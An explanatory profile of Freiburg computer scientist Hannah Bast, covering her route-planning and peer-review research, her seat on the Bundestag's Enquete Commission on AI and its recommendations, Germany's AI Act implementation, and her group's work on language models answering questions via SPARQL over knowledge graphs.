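# Hannah Bast on artificial intelligence and AI policy

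## Who is Hannah Bast, and how did she come to advise the Bundestag on AI?

Hannah Bast is a German computer scientist who has held the chair of Algorithms and Data Structures at the University of Freiburg since 2009. She works on route planning and search engines, and in 2010 Google Maps adopted a method of hers for finding bus and train connections. From 2018 to 2020 she was one of 19 outside experts on the Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament. An Enquete Commission is a temporary body in which members of parliament and outside experts study a subject together and recommend action, but it cannot make law. Such a body writes its texts collectively, so finding out what Bast herself thinks about AI policy requires distinguishing between her own words, texts she signed with others, and the positions of the commission or of the Greens,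 the party under whose name she sat.

She studied computer science and mathematics at Saarland University in Saarbrücken from 1988 and took her doctorate there in February 2000 under Kurt Mehlhorn, according to the University of Freiburg's *Curriculum Vitae* of her. She won the Otto Hahn Medal, a Max Planck Society award for young scientists, for her dissertation, *Provably Optimal Scheduling of Similar Tasks*. She then worked until 2007 at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, also in Saarbrücken, where she headed a group on information retrieval (the study of search) and applied algorithmics. In those years she shared a prize with Stefan Funke for computing shortest paths in road networks very fast, and received another for efficient search in very large databases. She was a visiting scientist at Google in Zürich from April 2008 to July 2009, before moving to Freiburg. She became dean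 of the engineering faculty there on 1 October 2018, four days after the commission first met.

The front page of Hannah Bast's chair at the University of Freiburg, *Professor Hannah Bast*, describes the group's work as "applied algorithmics". In practice that means solving a problem on paper and then writing, testing and maintaining the software. An older example of this work made her useful to Google, and the current one is QLever, a database for knowledge graphs, which store facts as subject, relation and object.

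### Transfer patterns

A simple journey planner starts at the traveller's stop and searches outward through the timetable until it reaches the destination. This is fast enough on a city's network, but too slow on a country's for a website that has to answer at once. Bast and a group of Google engineers found a way to do most of the searching beforehand. *Fast Routing in Very Large Public Transportation Networks Using Transfer Patterns* (Bast, Carlsson, Eigenwillig and colleagues, 2010) describes the method, which is based on two observations. Many of the best trips between two places have the same transfer pattern, meaning the sequence of stations at which the traveller changes vehicle, and a program can look up a direct connection very quickly.

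Take five stops, A to E, and an invented timetable. Someone wants to go from A to B.

| Service | Departures | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Tram from A through D to C | 8:00, then every 10 minutes | 12 minutes to C |
| Bus from C to B | 8:05, then every 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Direct bus from A through E to B | 8:15, then every hour | 20 minutes |
| Shuttle from D to E | every 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

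Before anyone asks a question, the program works out the best trips from A to B for every departure time in the day. Sometimes the best trip is the tram to C and then the bus, and sometimes it is the direct bus. The shuttle is so slow that a trip with a change at D is never the best. The program then discards the times, the line numbers and the stops where the passenger doesn't change, and stores only the patterns A-C-B and A-B, which include neither D nor E. It does the same for every other pair of stops, and separately prepares tables of direct connections.

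With the stored patterns, the planner needs only three kinds of lookup at query time: A to C, C to B, and A to B. Suppose the traveller is at A at 8:00. The 8:00 tram reaches C at 8:12, and the next bus from C leaves at 8:20 and reaches B at 8:30. The direct bus leaves A at 8:15 and reaches B at 8:35. If only arrival time matters, the tram and bus are the better option. If the traveller also minds changing, neither option is better on both counts, so the planner offers both. The same patterns apply all day, so for a traveller who reaches A at 8:12 the planner repeats the three lookups with the new time. The direct bus is now better, because it still arrives at 8:35, while taking the next tram means arriving at 8:45.

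Bast and her co-authors reported average query times of a few milliseconds on networks of up to half a billion arcs, the individual links that the program searches. Their version also handled walking between stations, services that run only on certain days, and queries that start from a street address. Eigenwillig (2016), who worked on directions for Google Maps, writes in *An Update on fast Transit Routing with Transfer Patterns* that in 2010 the search there became fast enough to redraw the route while the user was still dragging an endpoint across the map.

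The drawback is the preparation, which grows with the number of pairs of stops. A thousand stops make a million pairs, and ten thousand make a hundred million. The map of Germany that Eigenwillig reproduces has 251,763 stops, or more than 60 billion pairs. *Scalable Transfer Patterns* (Bast, Hertel and Storandt, 2016) addresses this weakness by cutting the network into clusters that have many connections inside and few to the outside. It stores complete patterns only within each cluster and then searches between the stops on the clusters' borders, which in Germany are about 4% of the total. Nobody had computed the patterns for the whole world, but Bast, Hertel and Storandt extrapolated from their experiments that these would fit into 30 gigabytes, a thousandth of their estimate for the basic method.

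The program calculates the best trips from the complete timetable. It does not use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. This bears on her role in Berlin because the commission later decided to use "AI system" to mean a learning system, as shown in the excerpts from its final report compiled by two of its members, Schröder and Röspel (2020). By that definition, the best-known work in the university's announcement of her appointment was not AI. She came to the commission as a specialist in algorithms, used to asking how many resources a computation needs and whether its result is guaranteed. That background is relevant to judging AI systems, but it is not the same as having built them.

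### The 2018 peer-review experiment

In the summer before the commission met, Bast chaired the more practical of the two tracks of the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA), a long-established conference. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where a programme committee chooses which submissions to accept. Bast set up two committees and had each judge all the submissions without contact with the other. The conference announced the plan in advance in ALGO 2018's *ESA 2018* and promised to publish a comparison of the two committees' decisions.

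Bast modelled her experiment on one from 2014, when the organisers of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a large machine-learning conference, had two halves of their committee review the same 166 papers. The two sets of accepted papers overlapped by only 43%. Bast wanted richer data on a smaller scale. Her slides, *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment* (Bast, 2018), describe an experiment with 51 submissions and two committees of 12, matched for seniority, continent and research topic, with eight men and four women on each. Members wrote their reviews without seeing anyone else's, then discussed the papers one at a time and adjusted their scores. At the end they compared the undecided papers with one another and voted.

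Each committee accepted 11 papers. The conference took every paper that either committee accepted, 15 in total, so the two had agreed on seven of their 11, or 64%. Bast gives 58% in *PART 1*, her article for Communications of the ACM, because there she counts each committee's top 12 papers. The overlap would have been 24% if papers were picked at random and 100% if the committees' judgement were perfectly consistent.

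It would be a mistake to read much into the difference between 58% and the 43% at NIPS. Bast's slides carry a warning that one paper dropping out and another coming in can shift the percentage by six or seven points, so the whole gap comes down to about two papers. She does not lean on the overlap herself and calls it "not the best number to look at". The results at the two ends of the scale are more telling:

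- Nine papers were "clear accepts" for one committee, with top marks from every reviewer. The other committee rejected four of the nine, and only two were clear accepts for both.
- One committee had 20 clear rejects and the other 17. Not one of these papers came into consideration for acceptance on the other side.

So the committees could reliably recognise weak papers but could not reliably agree on the best ones. Bast also measured how similarly the two committees ranked the papers still in contention, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is an identical order. The similarity rose from 46% to 63% after members discussed the papers individually, a statistically significant increase. It was 58% after the final round of comparison and voting, so that round, which takes up much of a committee's time, brought no improvement she could measure.

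She therefore proposes dropping the debates over borderline papers and admitting papers from a widened middle group by lottery, with odds that depend on their scores. She argues that this would be no more random than the present system and less biased. She would also accept more papers. She answers the objection that experiments of this kind take too much effort with "I don't buy this argument". She suspects that committees overrate their own objectivity, partly because a group that has worked hard on a decision tends to feel that it is fair. The article is about conferences and has no bearing on AI regulation, but it shows how Bast argues for changing the way an institution works. She writes in the first person, uses data, and ends with specific measures.

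In her author's note, Bast says that the article on the experiment took two years because she became dean and joined the Enquete Commission right after the conference.

### The commission and her seat on it

The Bundestag set up the commission on 28 June 2018. *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), a press release from the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion), describes a joint decision by the groups of the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the liberal FDP and the left-wing Die Linke. The Greens were not among them, but they had seats on the commission like every other group. According to the SPD group's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018), the commission had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts, who first met on 27 September 2018 in the presence of the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang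 Schäuble.

The parliamentary groups chose the experts. The Social Democrats, for example, presented their four in *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2018): the robotics researcher Sami Haddadin, the trade unionist Lothar Schröder, Lena-Sophie Müller of the digital-society network D21, and the lawyer Jan Kuhlen. Only Haddadin was there as a technical scientist. A group could use its places for technical knowledge, for links to organisations close to it, or for both.

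An expert's place on a parliamentary group's list is weak evidence of that expert's politics. The day after the commission's first meeting, Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist and one of its 19 experts, discussed it on a public panel (transcript in Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich 2019, *Künstliche Intelligenz*). He said that the FDP had proposed him, but that he belonged to no party and was there as a scientist, answerable to himself. The moderator, Constanze Kurz, who had sat on an earlier Enquete Commission, added that experts are formally independent. Burchardt also volunteered that he often agreed with the Greens.

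The first meeting was public and was broadcast on parliamentary television. The Greens wanted all the others to be public too, but Burchardt preferred to hold some behind closed doors, so that politicians could reveal their positions and a scientist could speak without his boss watching. The matter was still unsettled on the day of the panel. His case for closed doors is reasonable, but closed meetings make it harder to establish later what a particular expert argued, since the remarks do not reach the public.

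Much of the commission's work took place in six project groups, which covered the economy, the state, health, work (with education and research), mobility, and media. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a membership list dated 12 June 2020, shows Bast under the Greens as a deputy member of the group on health, which also dealt with nursing care and sport, and of the group on mobility, which also dealt with energy, logistics and the environment. Because the parliamentary groups named their own experts, the list is good evidence that the Greens nominated her, but not that she was a member of the party.

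Bast's rank as a deputy reflects how the Greens divided their places at least as much as any judgement of her. The party had one full seat and one deputy seat in each of the six project groups, and it gave all the full seats to members of parliament. In health that was Anna Christmann, who also chaired the group, and in mobility Dieter Janecek. The FDP had just as few seats and often did the reverse, with Burchardt as its full member for the economy and for media. Mobility was an obvious assignment for Bast, who had spent years on public transport routing, but nothing in her earlier career points to health in the same way.

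In *Freiburg computer scientist advises German parliament*, the University of Freiburg's 2018 announcement of the appointment, Bast said she saw it as one of her tasks to supply "factual information" on what AI could do at present and in the foreseeable future, what it could not do, and "what the risks really are". She was describing the job of a technical adviser and did not commit herself to any law, ban or spending programme. The word "really" suggests that she thought the public misjudged the risks, but it is unclear whether she thought people overestimated or underestimated them.

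## What did the commission recommend, and which positions can be attributed to Bast?

The commission handed over its final report on 28 October 2020, after 94 meetings of the full commission and its project groups. Schröder and Röspel put it at about 800 pages, with 71 dissenting statements and six replies to them. In dissenting statements, named members disagree with the majority or add to its position, so these are the best place to look for Bast's own policy positions. Whether she signed any of them has not been checked, so they are not yet evidence of her views. René Röspel, who spoke for the Social Democrats on the commission, recalled in the SPD-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that its 38 members had debated, analysed and "sometimes also argued" for two years.

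The report has an overall part on matters common to every field, such as data, law, ethics and risk, and six parts from the project groups.

### What the final report recommends on regulation

The commission defines AI systems as intelligent hardware or software systems that people design to solve complex problems. These systems take in data, analyse it and respond suitably. The commission then restricts the term to learning systems, which keep adapting while in use. It adds that people often find the resulting behaviour hard to understand, and much of its advice addresses that difficulty.

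In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the commission judged that no AI system came near human abilities and that this was very unlikely to change in the short or medium term. It therefore considered only "weak" AI that was already in use or looked realistic within a few years.

For its recommendations on risk, the Enquete Commission started from the White Paper on AI that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published in February 2020 to prepare legislation. It recommended that Germany help develop the paper into a single strategy for the whole EU, with instruments including certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. It warned against placing AI under general suspicion and wanted to restrict requirements to high-risk applications. The more critical a system is in a particular application, the more transparency the rules may require. Image-recognition software,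 for instance, would face few requirements if it sorted holiday photographs and many if it looked for tumours. But the recommendation, as Schröder and Röspel reproduce it, sets no threshold for high risk.

The recommendation also does not name a supervisor. It leaves open whether a new agency, the existing regulators of each sector or private testing bodies should handle certification and approval. The commission did want someone to monitor AI's effects on society continuously, and gave the labour ministry's AI observatory as an example. Such an observatory can report a problem but cannot take a product off the market.

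The commission recommends making AI transparent to the public through simple labels where people encounter an AI system, such as a chatbot, and explanations in plain language. It also recommends that providers make it possible to understand how a system reaches its decisions, to the degree that the people affected have an interest in knowing.

The commission's legal analysis is much more exact about public offices. German law lets a machine make an administrative decision on its own only where a statute expressly allows it and leaves the office no discretion. For example, a program can apply a rule that an office must pay a benefit to everyone below a fixed income. If the office has to decide whether a case involves hardship, a court must be able to examine its reasons, and the commission found that neural networks could not yet provide them. It concluded that such systems were unusable for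 discretionary decisions as long as they remained black boxes.

In 2020, no statute covered the remaining case, in which an official decides personally but sees a program's recommendation. The commission said that whether one was needed depended partly on how often officials simply follow the recommendation. If they nearly always do, the recommendation itself burdens the citizen, and parliament may have to authorise its use.

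The commission started from the view that existing liability law already applies to AI. A manufacturer whose product contains a learning component is subject to the same product liability as any other manufacturer. On privacy, the commission wanted to keep the balance that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) strikes between data protection and innovation, and to clear up uncertainties partly through codes of conduct and certification. It also suggested examining whether deliberately re-identifying people in anonymised data should become a crime.

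### Health and mobility

Bast was a deputy in two project groups, both of which published summaries of their results before the final report. The commission (Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz) dated the health group's summary 18 December 2019.

The group favoured the wide use of AI in medicine. Its examples include software that detects cancer in medical images, speech analysis that picks up early signs of Alzheimer's disease, and automatic monitoring of blood values in intensive care, which can reveal sepsis sooner. It thought the main obstacles lay in the hospitals and their data. The association of German university hospitals had estimated that each hospital was underinvesting in information technology by five to ten million euros a year, and the group wanted the federal and state governments to close the gap together. It also proposed a national register of treatment data for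 research. Patients would choose whether to release their data and how much, and could withdraw consent later. Separate trust centres would remove or encode patients' identities before the data reached the register.

Regulators normally test a medical device in a fixed form, but an AI system that keeps learning may behave differently a year after it passes. The group's main regulatory proposal was that the German government press for EU approval law that takes account of this and provides a route for systems to develop further after approval. It also asked for clear certification requirements for AI software in medical technology. It was more tentative on liability, asking the government to examine whether manufacturers should have to carry insurance or provide equivalent cover.

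The last of the group's ten recommendations is that patients should be able to refuse AI, but only if the refusal does not cause disproportionate costs for the public health system or disadvantages for other patients. If treatment without AI became much more expensive than treatment with it, this condition might leave patients with little right to refuse.

TMF, a network for medical research, welcomed the health group's results two days later and called for quick talks on a uniform data protection practice across Germany (TMF, 2019). Its members' work depends on access to health data.

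The mobility group finished later, and its summary, the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), is dated 7 September. The group calls data sharing one of the dominant themes of its work, if not the dominant one. The passage closest to Bast's own field deals with platforms for trips that combine several means of transport, such as a train and a shared car. The group wanted data to be freely available and operators to exchange it in standard formats. A journey planner needs this because it can only suggest connections whose timetables it has. The group also wanted the state, as the main owner of the railway company Deutsche Bahn, to require the company to use existing AI methods as soon as possible.

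The group wanted lawmakers to check first whether existing liability rules were adequate, above all for self-driving vehicles, and to change the law only where they fell short. It preferred clear rules in advance to a series of court rulings after accidents. It was reluctant to add new certification standards because they might slow development. It said testers should begin with existing standards for systems without AI, and more specific ones could follow if necessary.

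The group also called for a research programme on verification and validation, which establish whether a system meets its specification and whether it is fit for its purpose. It considered this field almost untouched for AI systems. The two proposals are a little hard to reconcile, since ordinary standards are a doubtful basis for certifying a system if nobody yet knows how to verify it.

### Praise and criticism

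Bitkom (2020), the German digital industry's association, praised the report highly on the day it was published. Its president, Achim Berg, called it a "mammoth work" and a lasting work of reference. Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, had been one of the commission's experts, so Bitkom was not a detached judge. Berg also mainly praised the report as an overview, which doesn't show that he agreed with every recommendation.

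Hoffmann (2020) was much less impressed in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article about journalism in the weekly *Jungle World*. Programs had begun to write some kinds of article, and algorithms influenced what readers saw. She found that the commission had no convincing answers to the questions this raised. Her criticism concerns media, a field in which Bast had no seat, and does not address the proposals on health and mobility.

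### The EU AI Act and the German law

The EU has since adopted its own AI Act, which also sorts AI by risk. The German government's bill to implement it, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, lists the Act's main elements as bans on certain practices, special requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules for certain systems, and support for innovation, especially in smaller companies. The Act was to apply in principle from 2 August 2026. By then, a package of EU amendments known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed parts of it, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026).

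Like the commission's recommendations, the Act puts the heaviest demands on high-risk uses and requires more openness in some other cases. The commission, for example, recommended labels for chatbots. The Act goes further by banning some practices outright, whereas the commission's recommendations on risk refer to certification, approval and voluntary commitments.

The Act and the commission's recommendations both build on the European White Paper, which is enough to explain why they are alike. Their likeness therefore doesn't show that the Act followed the commission's advice. In 2020 the German government said that it "expressly" welcomed the creation of the commission, in an answer that the Deutscher Bundestag published, but this didn't commit the government to any of the commission's proposals.

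Germany has now settled a question about supervision that the commission's recommendations on risk left open. A new law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that already regulates networks such as energy, telecommunications and railways, the central supervisor for AI. The Bundestag debated the law on 11 June 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), and ntv reported the next day that it had passed (*Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland*, 2026). It took effect on 29 July (Schäfer, *Bundesnetzagentur*).

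The Bundesnetzagentur shares supervision with other authorities. Legal scholars who discussed the draft at a Science Media Center briefing described a system in which existing sector authorities keep their role, while the EU's AI Office handles general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many purposes. During the bill's passage, members of parliament gave the Bundesnetzagentur further tasks, including keeping a national register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, according to the changes the Deutscher Bundestag printed in June. The committee's version of the bill, also from the Bundestag, requires the government to evaluate the whole structure within 18 months of the law taking effect, which would be by the end of January 2028.

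### What can be attributed to Bast

In both project groups' summaries, Bast's name appears only in the list of members at the end. Each summary has a note that it reflects the majority position and that dissenting statements would follow in the final report, but neither records how anyone voted.

According to the Bundestag's membership list, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, who were governing Germany together, held eight of the 13 full seats in both groups, counting their experts. If those eight agreed, they had a majority without the Greens. The Greens plausibly supported much of the health group's text, since their member Anna Christmann chaired the group, but this is a guess about the party and a weaker one about Bast, its deputy.

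Bast's two groups also differed on regulation. The health group asked for clear certification requirements for AI software, while the mobility group wanted to start from the standards that apply to everything else. A member could consistently support both, because a tumour detector and a program that plans freight traffic can do different kinds of damage. But Bast's membership in the two groups doesn't show her general attitude to regulation. If she signed no dissenting statement, that would show only that she found the result acceptable or did not think her objections worth a separate text.

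Lothar Schröder, the trade unionist among the Social Democrats' experts, compared the report with 21 demands of his union, ver.di, and published the result as traffic-light ratings. He judged that the report matched 15 of the demands, partly matched four and failed to meet two, which were protection for whistleblowers and state-funded part-time training. Readers can therefore tell what Schröder wanted and did not get, but no similar list by Bast is known.

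Without it, readers might infer her positions from her party or her profession, and the economy group's work offers an example of each. The Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019) records in a footnote that a minority of the group thought only AI that serves the common good deserved public support, not AI as such. The majority's text in the final report is broader, recommending the promotion of uses that promise a benefit to society *or* lasting economic value. The minority would presumably have removed the reference to economic value.

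The footnote gives no reason to attribute the minority's view to Bast, though she may well agree with it. It names neither people nor parties, so it doesn't show that the minority included the Greens. The Greens' members in that group were Danyal Bayaz and, as deputy, Dieter Janecek, and Bast had no seat there. Even if the footnote had named the Greens, their position would not have bound her as an independent expert.

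The economy group's part of the final report also recommends checking which tasks other methods of computer science could solve, because those methods are easier to make transparent. This fits Bast's work as a specialist in algorithms whose best-known program uses no machine learning. But the recommendation can't safely be attributed to her, because she had no seat in that group and several other commission members were also computer scientists.

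No statement on regulation in Bast's own name has turned up, either from her time on the commission or afterwards. When the commission presented its results to the public on 28 September 2020, Christmann gave the Greens' summing-up, according to the programme in the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020). Other experts have commented in their own names. On the day the Bundestag voted on the German law implementing the AI Act, Dehmel called it good news for companies that develop or use AI because it gave them more legal certainty (Bitkom, *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, 2026). Bast may have made similar comments, so far unnoticed, in a newspaper interview or on a panel. Her only known words about her task on the commission are in the university's 2018 announcement.

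## What has Bast said and shown about what AI systems can do?

Bast's known public remarks on language models are nearly as scarce as her remarks on regulation. The clearest appeared in Dein SPIEGEL (2024), the children's edition of the German weekly *Der Spiegel*, where she called the technology "a revolution, comparable to the invention of the internet". Before quoting her, the article explained ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It also mentioned that some researchers compare such programs to parrots, and presented Bast as someone who instead sees great technical progress. No test could settle her claim, because it concerns historical importance rather than any particular ability, but nothing that models have done since makes it look exaggerated. It is unclear from the quotation whether she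 welcomes the revolution.

Two earlier appearances are less well documented. The University of Freiburg's *Information event on the use of ChatGPT in research and teaching* (2023) announced Bast as one of the experts for a discussion on 15 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT came out, but it was written before the event and so doesn't include what she said. Apparently in the same year, she discussed the new chatbots with the physicist Harald Lesch and the science editor Marco Smolla on the German programme *Terra X Lesch & Co*. Schenk, who recommended the video on a website of the insurer Ergo, lists the questions, such as whether these programs are really intelligent and what they mean for jobs. He says that Bast tried out AI live, but he doesn't report any of her answers.

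Her research papers contain much more. She wrote the recent ones on language models with Sebastian Walter, a member of her group and the first author of each, so the claims are joint. These papers deal with one narrow ability, answering factual questions from a knowledge graph.

### Knowledge graphs and QLever

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, such as *Pulp Fiction*, director, Quentin Tarantino. Wikidata, the largest open graph on general subjects, has around 20 billion triples about more than 120 million items, according to *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (Walter and Bast, 2026). Because names are ambiguous, every item and relation has an identifier. The film *Pulp Fiction* is Q104123, while the ordinary term "pulp fiction" is Q351718.

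To find out where the film's director was born, a user writes a query in SPARQL, the standard language for knowledge graphs:

```
SELECT ?birthplace WHERE {
  wd:Q104123 wdt:P57 ?director .
  ?director wdt:P19 ?birthplace .
}
```

P57 means "director" and P19 means "place of birth". The words with question marks are blanks, and the query engine looks for every way to fill them that matches stored triples. Here it fills the first with Tarantino and the second with Knoxville.

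QLever, whose development Bast leads, is an engine of this kind. She and Björn Buchhold presented it in 2017 as a way to combine SPARQL with text search. Some later work aimed to help people write queries, since few people remember identifiers such as Q104123, which stands for the film *Pulp Fiction*. *Efficient and Effective SPARQL Autocompletion on Very Large Knowledge Graphs* (Bast, Kalmbach and colleagues, 2022) describes suggestions that appear at any position in the query and fit what the user has already typed. After the identifier for *Pulp Fiction*, for instance, a user would see "director" but not "population".

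The suggestions come from further SPARQL queries, hence the title of an earlier version, *Efficient SPARQL Autocompletion via SPARQL* (2021). These queries run in the background, and the engine has to answer them while the user is still typing. The researchers compared QLever with two established engines, Virtuoso and Blazegraph, on a standard PC with 128 gigabytes of memory. In *GRASP*, Walter and Bast (2025) still rate QLever above both for hard queries, though it is their own group's software.

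### One question, answered two ways

Walter and Bast explain why language models need help with an example: who was the governor of Ohio at the end of 2011?

A model can answer from memory, using only what training stored in its network. The right answer is John Kasich, and a current model will very probably give it. But Kasich had only taken office that January, and an answer naming his predecessor, Ted Strickland, would read just as smoothly. *Knowledge Bases and Language Models* (2023) lists the typical faults: models fail to retain some facts and produce false ones, and their answers can change with the wording or language of the question. Newer models make fewer such mistakes on well-known facts, but the answer alone still gives the reader no evidence to check.

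A query can be checked, but it is harder to write. Wikidata has a single item for the office "governor of Ohio". It connects people to offices through the relation "position held", and attaches the start and end of the term to that connection. The query has to ask for someone whose term began by 31 December 2011 and either ended later or has no end date. Several things can go wrong:

- If the identifier for the office is wrong, the query returns nothing, or people who held some other office.
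- If the query asks for anyone who was governor *during* 2011, it returns Strickland as well as Kasich, without any error message.
- If it insists on an end date, it still finds Kasich, who left in 2019, but the same query about today would miss a governor who is still in office.
- If Wikidata itself has a wrong date, even a perfect query returns a wrong answer.

Someone who knows SPARQL can find the first three mistakes by reading the query. For the last one they would have to compare Wikidata with another source.

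Walter and Bast say that an unassisted model will almost certainly get the identifier wrong, and that its query for this question is "never 100% correct". This is their strongest statement about what language models cannot do, but it concerns the query rather than the answer and applies only to a model that cannot look anything up. They made it in July 2025, based on experience with the models of that time, and do not say how many attempts they observed. The general problem has persisted in later models, however. According to the description of Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP*, a talk at the Wikimania conference in 2026, many models write formally correct SPARQL but often lack a deeper understanding of how Wikidata organises its data. Wikimedia's remedy is also to give the model tools for exploring the graph.

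### GRASP: letting the model search first

In GRASP, the language model explores the graph before it settles on a query, much as a human expert would. For the Ohio question, a run could go like this:

1. The program gives the model the question, the names of the available graphs and a general instruction, which is the same for every graph.
2. The model requests a search for "governor of Ohio" and receives up to ten items with their identifiers.
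3. It requests some triples about the office or about a person who held it, and these show how Wikidata stores terms of office.
4. It writes a query, QLever runs it, and the model receives the resulting table or an error message.
5. It revises the query and tries again, or it ends the run with a final query and an answer in words. It can also give up and explain why.

The method needs no training on the particular graph. In a companion paper on the demonstration system, also titled *GRASP*, Walter and Bast (2025) report that with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the system averaged seven searches or other calls and 22.5 seconds per question on QALD-10. QALD-10 is a set of real questions for which experts wrote the reference queries.

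The scores measure how closely the table returned by the model's query matches the table from the reference query. Missing and extra rows both lower the score, and 100 is a perfect match. GPT-4.1 reached 72.5 on QALD-10, which Walter and Bast report as the best result to date. The previous best system reached 71.0 when they scored it the same way, a difference of about three questions on a sample of at most 200. Removing the search functions had a much clearer effect, lowering the score of the open model Qwen2.5 72B from 61.7 to 43.8.

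They also had the model review its own final query. They write that this improves performance "across the board", but their figures are mixed. GPT-4.1's score rose from 44.2 to 58.5 on one set of complex questions but dropped from 72.5 to 70.6 on QALD-10.

GRASP did badly on two specialised graphs, scoring 17.3 on OpenStreetMap's map data and 20.7 on the protein database UniProt, with 50 questions for each. In DBLP, a database of computer science papers, the route from a paper to its citations goes through a second kind of identifier, and the models didn't find this route. Walter and Bast say that experts find this hard too.

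Walter and Bast found no single main source of error across the graphs, but on all of them the model tended to skip the search for a relation and make one up, even after its queries had failed. In DBLP, it would write "author" where the graph has "authoredBy". Walter and Bast then added a simple rule to the demonstration system so that the program does not run a query containing an identifier that no earlier search has returned. This raised the score on one set of DBLP questions from 51.0 to 66.8 without any change to the model.

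### GRISP: a small model with training

GRASP is slow and works best with large, expensive models. In *GRISP*, Walter and Bast (2026) instead train a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on pairs of questions and correct queries. The trained model runs on a single consumer graphics card.

The model first writes several drafts of the query with ordinary words where the identifiers should go, such as "Pulp Fiction" and "director". The program then replaces these words from left to right. It searches the graph for "Pulp Fiction", and the model ranks the candidates, including the film and the ordinary term. If the film comes first, the program looks up which relations the film has in the graph and gives the model only those to choose from for "director". If the ordinary term comes first, the program finds no suitable relation and goes back to try the film. QLever's autocompletion is based on the same idea,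 but with a human user choosing instead of a language model.

All of this requires many queries, so it needs a fast engine. The University of Freiburg's *GRISP material* shows that the group used its own copy of QLever with Wikidata data from February 2026. The simplest questions took 2.3 seconds on average, including the model's work, every search and the final query.

Walter and Bast compared the two methods on questions for which both had produced a query:

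| Question set | Knowledge graph | Training pairs | GRASP with GPT-4.1 | GRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | Freebase | 27,639 | 44.5 | 77.0 |
| WQSP | Freebase | 3,453 | 52.3 | 73.3 |
| WWQ | Wikidata | 2,431 | 75.3 | 78.8 |
| QALD-10 | Wikidata | 412 | 72.7 | 44.5 |
| QALD-7 | Wikidata | 100 | 79.8 | 46.7 |
| SPINACH | Wikidata | none of its own | 40.8 | 29.3 |

The small model scores higher than GRASP when it has thousands of training examples, by a wide margin on Freebase, an older graph that has since closed, but it scores far lower when it has few. Walter and Bast trained the small model on other data for SPINACH, a collection of difficult requests from a Wikidata forum. Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4.1 since these tests, so the GRASP column probably understates what the method could do in late 2026.

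Walter and Bast also tested where GRISP goes wrong by giving it correct drafts, so that it only had to find the identifiers. Its score on QALD-10 rose from 46.5 to 94.6. In 2025 they had named two difficulties, finding the right identifiers and getting the finer points of the query right. GRISP has nearly solved the first, and most of its remaining errors arise when the model turns the question into a draft.

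Such errors are hard for a program to detect. GRISP accepts the first query that runs and returns something. Walter and Bast give the example of a list of all British monarchs that omits Elizabeth II, which is plainly wrong to a human reader but passes this test. They would like to add a plausibility check, which they consider easy with a large model, but they don't yet know how to do it with a small one. They warn users not to "blindly" trust the queries or their results.

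### What the scores measure

Walter and Bast found, when they built a larger training set, that the scores should be read with some caution. They took real queries that people had sent to Wikidata in 2017 and 2018 and ran GRASP in reverse, so that a language model repaired each query and wrote matching questions. The set has grown to 335,450 pairs, more than eleven times as many as the largest comparable earlier set.

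Walter and Bast trained one version of GRISP on the older question sets and another on the new one. On SimpleQuestions, one of the older sets, the first version scored 90.5 and the second 41.4. But when GPT-4.1 mini compared the two versions' queries without seeing the reference, it preferred the second version in 46.9% of cases and the first in 28.1%. Walter and Bast conclude that SimpleQuestions and two other sets mainly reward a model for learning the conventions of their reference queries. That is plausible, but GPT-4.1 mini is also a language model and may have shared some of the second version's mistakes. A similar weakness of the new training set is that its final filter only removes queries that fail or return nothing, which doesn't guarantee that the generated question means the same as the query.

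Bast and Walter declared that they had used no generative AI for their 2025 GRASP demonstration paper. For GRISP, they used coding assistants on non-critical parts and AI to polish their prose, and they say they carefully checked the resulting text in every case.

Together, the papers make a good case that a language model is more reliable when it can search a database and has to produce a query that others can inspect. They don't establish how reliable a system needs to be, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do and to whom. A score of 72.7 may be fine for a film quiz but unacceptable in an office that decides on benefits. Someone could cite GRASP to support a law requiring AI systems to show where their answers come from, or as proof that researchers are solving the problem without one, but Walter and Bast argue for neither position.
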